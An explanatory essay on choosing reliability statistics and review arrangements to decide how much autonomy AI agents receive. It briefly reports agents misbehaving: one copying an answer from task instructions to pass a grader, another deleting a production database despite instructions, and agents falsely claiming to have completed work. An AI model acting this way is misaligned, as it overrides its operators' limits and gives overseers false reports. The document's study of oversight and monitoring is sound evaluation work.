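# Which reliability statistic should determine how much autonomy an AI agent gets

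## Four ways to score an agent, and what autonomy means

An AI agent is a language model and the software, called a harness, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The model on its own takes in text and produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, searching a database or sending a message, and feeds the results back so the model can produce the next step. Companies now give agents work like repairing software, issuing refunds and updating insurance claims. Someone has to decide how much of that work an agent may do without a person checking it, and much of the evidence for that decision comes from tests.

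The terms used in those tests are fairly settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A run, which the guide calls a trial, is one attempt by an agent at one task. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks each run as a success or a failure. It is best for the grader to check what the agent actually changed, because the agent's own account can be wrong. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a seat when the airline's database holds no reservation. The result measures the model and the harness together, so an old model in a new harness is a new agent, and earlier results may no longer hold for it.

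A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with graders. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox-Bench, whose 507 tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance and internal staff support. The agent talks with a simulated customer or employee, who reveals some facts only when asked, and uses tools to change records in a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with what the task required, and the agent succeeds only if every check passes. An agent that refunds the right customer still fails if it also changed someone else's order. Two agents that reach the correct records in different ways both succeed.

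Graders make mistakes in both directions, and those mistakes carry over into any statistic based on their marks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test, as written, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks on a clinical task about annotating genetic variants even though it had copied the answer from the task's instructions instead of computing it as required.

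### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

Sediqin and colleagues ran that clinical task five times with the same model, settings and instructions. The agent passed on the first, second and fourth runs and failed on the third and fifth. Results also varied on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. Claude Fable 5.1 had a recorded pass on 43 tasks, but it failed 21 of them at least once in five runs.

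Part of the explanation is how a language model produces text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Outputs still differ at temperature zero, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to the load on the server. The server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, the order affects the sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Such a difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the software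 picks. In a chat, the user gets a slightly different sentence, but an agent may open a different file and base its later actions on it.

Randomness in execution is only one cause of inconsistency, and perhaps not the main one. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, separating the effects of random variation during execution, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's strategy between runs. Removing randomness from token selection made two of three agents more consistent and the third less so, and all three still failed some repeat attempts at tasks they could sometimes do. Clearer instructions helped more regularly. An agent built on GPT-5 completed 45.4% of tasks in all three attempts with the original wording, and 57.6% once the researchers spelled out what counted as success.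 They took the missing details from the grader's code, which a real customer could not do, so the gain is probably near the most that better wording can achieve.

Variation of this size can hide the differences a buyer wants to see. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six pairings of agent and model the same task of improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings. They scored each result on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. In comparisons of three runs each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28 to 44% of the time.

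The outcome of a single run is a random draw that depends on a fixed success probability. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use this term for the chance that one run of a given agent on a given task succeeds. Nobody knows its exact value, and repeating the task can change the outcome but not the probability. The probability depends on the task, the agent and the grader, so a task has no difficulty independent of which agent attempts it and how strictly the grader marks the result.

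### The four statistics

A tester who has run an agent several times on each task can summarize the results in four common ways. Best-of-k success (pass@k in most papers) is the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds. Average success (pass@1) is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. All-of-k success (pass^k) is the chance that all k runs on a task succeed. The severe-failure rate is the share of runs that end in harm above a stated level, whether or not the agent completed the task.

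An agent that succeeds at a task with probability 0.7 has an average success rate of 70%. If it makes three independent runs, all three fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so best-of-3 success is 97.3%. All three succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so all-of-3 success is 34.3%. In the remaining 63% of cases, some runs succeed and others fail. The 97.3% and 34.3% figures both accurately describe the same agent, and the gap between them grows with more runs. With twenty runs, at least one success is almost certain, but all twenty succeed less than 0.1% of the time, so neither figure means much without k, the number of runs.

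In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) treat best-of-k as an optimistic bound on performance and all-of-k as a pessimistic one, and recommend that researchers consider both. They also observe that most researchers run an agent only once per task. One run per task gives a rough estimate of average success but doesn't show how consistently the agent would succeed on the same task.

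The gap is large in practice. Li and colleagues ran each model twenty times on every Thinkingbox task. Qwen3.8-27B had a best-of-20 success of 89.35%, an average of 51.70% and an all-of-20 success of 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.50% and had an all-of-20 success of 47.53%. Opus 5 leads by about fifteen points on average success, but its all-of-20 success is more than four times as high. If Qwen had the same 0.517 chance of success on every task, it would succeed twenty times in a row on about two tasks in a million. It did so on more than one in ten, so some tasks must have been close to certain for it and others harder than the average suggests.

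Two agents with the same average can therefore be very different things to work with, which is one of the complaints that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make about accuracy as a measure. Their other complaint concerns harm. A grader that records only success or failure gives the same zero to a badly formatted report and to a deleted file. They cite the case of Replit, a company whose AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Three invented agents, each with an average of 70%, bring out both points:

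| Agent | Best-of-3 | Average | All-of-3 | Severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability 0.7 on every task; failures harmless | 97.3% | 70% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Always succeeds on 70% of tasks, never on the rest; failures harmless | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Success probability 0.7 on every task; one run in a hundred deletes a database | 97.3% | 70% | 34.3% | 1% |

An owner who learns which tasks the agent in the middle row fails can keep those tasks away from it. This would not work for the agent in the top row, which may fail on any task. The agent in the bottom row has the same best-of-k, average and all-of-k success as the top one, and no statistic computed from passes and fails would reveal its deletions, because such statistics do not measure how bad a failure is. Milletarì and Kundu accept this limit on their own framework and say that success statistics support an evaluation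 of severity but do not replace it.

An agent can also cause harm while completing its task. It may answer a customer's question correctly but expose another customer's address. A strict grader of the Thinkingbox kind can catch unwanted changes to the database, but a grader that checks only the requested result records a pass. This is why the definition of the severe-failure rate includes the clause "whether or not the agent completed the task". Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, an average would obscure that harm.

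### Autonomy as a review arrangement

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a decision separate from capability, although people often speak of the two as rising together. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a narrow, simple job.

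Graded scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues for rating risk, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and also cites SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues have five levels, each named for the user's role. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant supplies preferences and advice while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs a password, gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, Feng and colleagues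 describe how one agent, with the same tools and the same request for a research report, would behave at each level.

The scale is good at describing the conversation between a user and an agent. Someone deciding about unsupervised work needs to know a slightly different thing, which is whether anybody can catch a failure before it does damage. For that purpose it is more useful to define autonomy by the review arrangement, meaning who or what checks the agent's work, and whether the check comes before or after the work takes effect. There are four steps, from least autonomy to most:

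1. A person approves every action before the agent carries it out.
2. The agent works alone, and a person reviews the output before it takes effect.
3. The output takes effect at once, and a person reviews a sample of it afterwards.
4. Nobody reviews the output.

The two scales match only at the ends, and only roughly. Feng and colleagues' operator approves whatever the agent proposes to do, which is close to approving every action. Their observer reviews nothing in advance but could use the logs to review a sample. Between these, the approver's role spans more than one step, because the agent waits for consent before a large payment but sends routine messages that nobody checks. One agent is commonly at different steps for different kinds of action, so a decision about autonomy should specify the action as well as the agent.

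The steps differ in what happens between a failure and its consequences. Suppose an agent issues refunds. If a person reads each refund before the money moves, a wrong one takes up some of that person's time, provided the person notices it. If a person reads one refund in twenty a week later, most wrong refunds are paid and never recovered, and the review mainly shows that there is a problem. Rabanser and colleagues call the human who reviews work before it takes effect a backstop, and say this arrangement allowed coding assistants to be widely adopted despite their imperfect reliability. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

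How well human review works as a backstop depends on how much attention the reviewer pays. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping", in which users who have lost interest approve whatever the agent proposes. An arrangement that nominally requires review before effect may then provide no review at all. They also allow that involving a person can make the result worse, for example when the material is too complex for the user to follow. A checker can be any test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an agent's output. Automatic checkers do not get bored, though they also make errors.

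*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that organisations already grant autonomy on the strength of test results, and that regulators give them little help in choosing the measure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them by "standardised protocols and tools", but does not name a metric or a passing mark. Feng and colleagues would first test the agent with no human help, then add help in stages until its accuracy or pass rate reaches a threshold, and assign the level of autonomy from the amount of help it needed. They do not specify the threshold or which pass rate has to reach it. With a threshold of 90%, the agent with a success probability of 0.7 would qualify for full autonomy in the first test if scored by best-of-3, but not if scored by its average or by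 all-of-3, and none of these scores takes account of its severe-failure rate. Better models will not necessarily close the gap between these scores, since accuracy has so far risen faster than reliability.

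## Working out how often an agent may fail

A 95% success rate may be more than one job needs and far too little for another, so whoever decides an agent's autonomy has to work out how much harm its failures would do before looking at its test results. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, Lonkar (2026) recommends that organisations set their limits in advance and never relax them after seeing the errors. Otherwise they can too easily pick a threshold that the system they favour happens to pass.

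### Costing the failures

The first step is a list. For each kind of action, someone who knows the job writes down how the agent can fail, what an uncaught failure costs, whether anyone can undo it, and who would catch it. For an invented agent that handles a shop's refunds, the list might begin like this:

| Failure | Cost if nobody catches it | Can the shop undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
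| Refuses a refund that is due | $20 | Yes, by paying later | The customer |
| Pays a large refund to the wrong person | $500 | Sometimes | Accounts, at the end of the month |
| Sends one customer's details to another | $5,000 | No | Possibly nobody |
| Refunds every order from the past week | $50,000 | In part | Accounts, the same day |

Published lists of failures help with the first column, because people tend to think of wrong answers and forget other kinds of failure. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes agents that claim to have done something they did not do, make up a user's details, or stop before finishing every part of a task. A rough severity scale is a reasonable start for the second column. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error in an AI-drafted note from 0 to 5 by the harm it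 could do if nobody corrected it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. These scales rank failures, but someone still has to convert the scores into money to compare them with the price of review.

It is easy to be too optimistic when filling in the last two columns. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways errors develop, including effects that remain after a restore and wrong information that an agent stores and reuses. A shop can restore yesterday's customer database, but it cannot recall the letters the agent sent while the database was wrong. As for who would notice, customers will probably complain about a missing refund but not about a duplicate one, so cost estimates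 that rely on complaints will be too low.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a person reviews every output before it takes effect. Let p be the agent's success probability, r the cost of reviewing one task, d the share of failures the reviewer catches, and C the cost of a failure that nobody catches. With review, the average cost per task is r + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × C, which is the price of the review plus the failures that get past it. Without review, the average cost is (1 − p) × C. Subtracting one from the other, dropping review pays when

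(1 − p) × d × C < r.

The left side is the loss that review prevents on an average task. Dividing both sides by d × C gives r / (d × C), the highest failure rate at which going without review is worthwhile.

A review that takes five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour costs $5. If the reviewer catches 80% of failures, the tolerable failure rate is 31% when an uncaught failure costs $20, 1.25% when it costs $500, and 0.0125%, or one task in 8,000, when it costs $50,000. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 5% failure rate, which is well below the tolerable rate in the first case, four times that rate in the second, and 400 times in the third.

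Lonkar derives an equivalent condition for single entries in a document, replacing d with the probability that an entry is wrong after review. This form also covers reviewers who introduce errors into correct entries. If reviewed entries are wrong more often than unreviewed ones, review is not worthwhile even when it is free.

The simple version leaves out the cost of repairing what the reviewer catches. If a repair costs $10, catching a $500 failure saves $490, which barely changes the result. Catching a $20 failure saves only $10, so the tolerable rate doubles to 62.5%. Review can also cost far more than $5. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports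 that physicians may spend longer editing an AI's draft reply than they would need to write one. In that case it may be better not to use the agent, an option the break-even rule leaves out.

The rule can also test general claims about how reliable agents must be. In their article *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before reliability stops being a concern. They present this as their view and do not derive it from costs. With the review above, those rates are the break-even points for failures that cost $6,250 and $625,000. This range seems about right for work that risks serious financial or physical harm, but much too demanding for most office work.

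An experiment by Lijo shows that the rule can do harm when it is applied with the wrong failure rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures and at most one planted error. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and caught every planted error, so the break-even failure rate was 27/600, or 4.5%. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it did roughly what the rule recommends. At 2% it usually checked nothing, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. Lijo then told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. It skipped checking altogether in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of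 later damage.

The reviewer calculated correctly from a bad estimate of p. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, underestimating the failure rate by a factor of ten causes nearly five times as much loss as overestimating it by the same factor, as long as the true rate is well above break-even. This is a good reason to use a cautious estimate of p in the rule instead of the average from a test.

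### Where the rule breaks down

The rule uses one success probability for all tasks, although p differs from task to task. An owner can therefore review only the tasks on which the agent is likely to fail. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answered audit questions about patients' records and stated how confident they were, on the assumption that clinicians would review the less confident answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% with human help would require review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The amount of review differs because it depends on how well an agent's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, which average success does not measure. The exact percentages depend on how often the clinicians are assumed to get a case right.

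The rule also assumes that the tenth failure costs as much as the first. Ten wrong refunds to ten customers may well cost ten times as much as one, but ten in a row to the same customer may drive that customer away, and a few hundred may attract a regulator's attention. When rare, very large losses make up most of the total, the typical cost of a failure is a poor estimate of C.

A related problem is that failures can arrive together, because copies of an agent share the same model and a change to one web form can defeat all of them at once. Suppose an insurer's agents handle 1,000 claims a day with a failure rate of 1%. That could mean ten failures every day, or 1,000 failures on one day in a hundred. If the total cost is just the sum of the cost of each failure, both patterns cost the same in the long run. But staff who can correct ten claims a day would need more than three months to clear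 the bad day's backlog. One advantage of clustering is that a reviewer who samples one claim in twenty would discover the bad day almost immediately. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes another way for failures to cluster, in which one agent builds on another's wrong output.

The assumption that d stays at 0.8 is probably the one that fails most often. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing permission requests with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same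 commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review is a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, so people guarding their own files may well do better.

Physicians did somewhat better with simulated patients, though not well. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The medical information service epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

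*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of them when one item in ten was a target. Reviewers have done better where errors were common. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns doctors' speech into notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about seven in eight. A reviewer who finds a mistake in most notes has good reason to keep looking. The tasks are too different for this comparison to prove that rarity made the difference, but a reviewer's catch rate on an agent that errs often is unlikely to hold for one that errs rarely.

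Under the rule, the tolerable failure rate rises as d falls, even though the agent is no safer. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of failures instead of 80%, the tolerable rate for a $500 failure rises from 1.25% to 7.4%, because the review catches so few failures that little is lost by dropping it. An agent that fails 7% of the time would cost about $35 a task with or without this review. In that case the owner should improve the review, find another checker or keep the agent away from the work. Owners can measure d as these studies did, by planting known failures among the agent's outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches.

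Finally, a company that works out C will naturally count its own losses, but some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Princeton University cites the 2024 case of Moffatt v. Air Canada, which made an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Liability turns some of the customer's loss into a cost for the company, but only when the customer notices the loss and pursues it. Even with better accounting, the rule would face the moral objection that it allows a company's savings to outweigh an injury to somebody else. Anyone who accepts this objection will want a fixed limit on such injuries however large the savings, much as Rabanser and colleagues treat their safety measures as hard constraints. But every service, including those run by people, imposes some risk on its customers. A limit of zero would forbid them all, and setting any other limit requires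 weighing harm against benefit again.

### Which statistic fits which arrangement

The costs and the review arrangement together determine which of the four statistics deserves the most weight.

| Kind of work | Review arrangement | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are cheap and independent | A person reviews a sample afterwards, or nobody reviews | Average success |
| Every item must be right | Nobody reviews the items one by one | All-of-k success, where k is the number of items |
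| The agent can retry, and anyone can undo a failed attempt | A trustworthy checker tests each attempt before it takes effect | Best-of-k success, where k is the number of attempts allowed |
| A failure can do severe harm | Nobody could stop the harm in time | A limit on the severe-failure rate, in addition to one of the others |

The case for average success is that it alone determines expected cost when every failure costs the same and the costs add up. If an agent labels 100,000 product photos and each wrong label costs 20 cents, it does not matter which labels are wrong. Average success is a weaker guide to cost when failures are more expensive on hard tasks, because it counts all tasks equally. It also ignores inconsistency, which can be harmful in itself. In an example from Princeton University, an airline's agent creates legal liability by approving a refund for three of five identical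 requests and denying it for the other two.

All-of-k success suits work in which one failure spoils the whole. An agent that gets each figure right 99% of the time will produce a flawless report of 30 figures only 74% of the time, if its errors are independent. But benchmarks measure all-of-k by repeating the same task, and a report consists of different tasks. The invented agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an all-of-3 success of 70%, but it would get three different tasks, chosen at random, all right only 34.3% of the time. A benchmark's all-of-k figure therefore fits a job that repeats one task, such as a nightly backup. For a batch of k different tasks, average success raised to the power k is the better estimate. All-of-k is too strict when someone can correct one bad item without redoing the others.

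The argument for best-of-k is that, with a good checker, failed attempts use only computing time, so an agent that succeeds once in five attempts can be as useful as one that succeeds every time. But a failed attempt may already have sent an email or moved money, and checkers also make errors. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses an organisation that chooses how many attempts an agent gets and how strict the checker is, and passes the task to a person if no attempt succeeds. More attempts or a looser checker can increase the share of tasks the agent finishes alone, but neither guarantees better answers. The paper therefore recommends automating as many tasks as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit the organisation sets.

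The argument for a separate limit on severe harm is partly mathematical. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average of several scores, one system can have a higher average than another and still be worse on the score that matters most. For example, if handling money correctly counts for 20% of the total, an agent that scores zero on it and perfectly on everything else gets 0.8, and beats an agent that scores 0.7 throughout. A separate limit prevents this. But an agent that refuses every task never causes severe harm by acting, so the limit is of little use without a measure of success. A limit on the rate also doesn't account for the number of tasks. One severe failure in 10,000 tasks means one a year for a small office that handles 10,000 tasks a year, and about two a week for a company that handles a million.

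### Comparing the agent with a person

Many people would base the target on the error rate of the person or process that the agent would replace. The advantage is that this compares the agent with a real alternative instead of with perfection. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes found six omissions. When six physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. A tester who compared the drafts with an ideal note would have faulted the AI for omissions that the physicians also made in most cases.

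Requiring the agent to match the human failure rate can be too strict, because it ignores the money the agent saves. Suppose a person does a task for $30 and fails 1% of the time, and an agent does it for $1. The agent is cheaper as long as its extra failures cost an average of less than $29 per task. If a failure costs $500, the agent may fail up to 6.8% of the time. If a failure costs $50,000, the limit is 1.06%, close to the human rate.

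Lijo instead asks how much time a failure would have to take up before it cancelled out the time saved. The example is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a consulting task that they expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-percentage-point increase in errors gives 47 minutes per extra error. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could catch and correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

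Matching the human failure rate can also be too lax a standard. A clerk's mistakes often reach a supervisor who knows what to look for, and a company that replaces the clerk may lose that check as well, so a fair comparison covers both whole processes, including their checks. An unsure employee can also ask for help, but an agent may not recognize when it needs help. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on one of their two benchmarks, most models did no better than chance at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. Copies of an agent may also all make the same mistake, unlike a group of clerks. Because agents are cheap, companies will use them for more work, so an equal failure rate can still mean many more failures.

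People seem to care about the kind of mistake as well as the number. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants' ratings of an AI that looked for people in images depended on both the number and the plausibility of its misses. This is evidence about acceptance more than harm, since a missed person is in the same danger whether or not the miss was plausible. But an agent that fails as often as a person may still lose the public's trust if its failures look like ones no person would make.

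### How people grant autonomy in practice

Most users don't appear to work out a tolerable failure rate. The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder work, which would need more correction.

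Anthropic also sampled about a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks fail more often and do more damage, they would seem to need more human involvement. One explanation for the lower figure is that complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step makes r very large. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but nearly half were in software engineering, where testing is easy and developers can usually restore an earlier version. The irreversible share may be higher in other fields. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

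Other companies seem to supervise their agents more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Later figures from Anthropic suggest that impatience plays a part. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task. Reading one plan takes less time than reading dozens of requests, and the plan shows what the agent is trying to do, so people may review more carefully in less time if they check plans instead of single actions.

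Some users do consider whom the agent's mistakes would affect. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent work on all of his own code without asking, but reviews each comment it makes on his behalf on other teams' code.

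## When best-of-k success may count

Best-of-k success began as a way to measure programs that write other programs, where a failed attempt uses only a little computing time and running the code shows whether it works. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. The system proposed many translations of each line and tried combinations until one passed a set of public tests. It then submitted that single program, which the researchers also graded on hidden tests. The system succeeded 25.6% of the time when it used only the most likely translation of each line, and 44.7% of the time with a budget of 100 trials. A user could have received the higher success rate, because the system chose its program without using the hidden tests.

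*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python, and gave pass@k its present form. The paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (short checks that a piece of code gives the expected output). The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed its tests. The same tests therefore selected the winning attempt and graded it, which, as the researchers noted, amounts to letting an oracle pick. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in a single attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from 100 attempts. When the researchers instead submitted the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as the gain with the tests.

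### Estimating best-of-k from a set of runs

The obvious way to measure best-of-k is to run the agent k times on a task and see whether any run succeeds. Each task then yields only a yes or a no, which may well change the next time. Chen and colleagues make n runs instead, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With three successes in ten runs and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Any group of k runs is k independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the groups keeps that expected value and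 removes much of the noise.

A simpler formula puts the observed success rate c/n in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its results are too low on average, because an unlucky set of runs lowers the result more than a lucky set raises it. For a success probability of 0.3, the true best-of-5 success rate is 83.2%, but the simpler formula averages 76.0% over repeated tests of ten runs each. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so an agent can appear to improve just because someone ran it more often.

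Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and the tester then averages the results over tasks. Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula causes an error in the opposite direction. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model that solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The n in the formula must also count separate runs, but *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes implementations that count unit tests instead.

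A best-of-k score and an average from the same paper may come from different settings. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt, but at 0.8 when it had 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps if only one has to work but hurts if the user gets the first one.

### Two conditions for using it

Best-of-k is evidence for autonomy only if something can pick the right attempt and the failed attempts leave no trace.

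Without a checker, a common way to pick an answer is to take the one that appears most often. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* why this stops helping. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As it makes more attempts, the wrong answer becomes almost certain to win the vote, even though the right one almost certainly appears among the attempts. Iyengar reports that on MATH, voting stalls near 43% while best-of-k climbs to 98%. A person could pick instead, but they would have to review every task before the output takes effect, and might have to read five attempts instead of one. At $5 per attempt reviewed, that could cost $25 a task.

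An agent's attempts must leave no trace, which is easy to overlook because testers clean up between benchmark runs. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent's runs have side effects that testers must reset before the next run. Nobody resets a customer's inbox between attempts. Jiang and colleagues add that an engineer who uses a coding agent at work runs it once and needs that run to succeed.

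### Retrying with an imperfect checker

Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task correctly on each attempt, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The agent tries up to five times and delivers the first answer the checker accepts.

On each attempt, the chance of a right answer that the checker accepts is 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%. The chance of a wrong answer that it accepts is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. The checker rejects the other 64.5% of answers, and the agent tries again, up to five attempts in total. The checker rejects all five with probability 0.645^5, or 11.2%. Otherwise the user receives an answer, which is right with probability 28.5/35.5, or 80.3%. Overall, the user gets a right answer 71.3% of the time, a wrong one 17.5% of the time and none 11.2% of the time, while the agent's best-of-5 success is 83.2%.

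| Attempts allowed | Best-of-k | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | User gets no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0.02% |

Extra attempts make the user more likely to get an answer, but about one delivered answer in five is wrong however many attempts the agent makes. Iyengar proves the general result. If the checker accepts a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), which does not depend on the number of attempts. A better checker does raise this share. If this one accepted only 1% of wrong answers, then after five attempts the user would get a right answer 80.2% of the time and a wrong one 2.0% of the time.

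To decide how much autonomy to allow, the owner needs the success and failure rates of the agent, retries and checker as a single system. When the system returns no answer, the task can go to a person. But 17.5% of tasks end in a wrong answer that has already passed the only check, and the tolerable rate was 1.25% with the $5 review and $500 failure used earlier.

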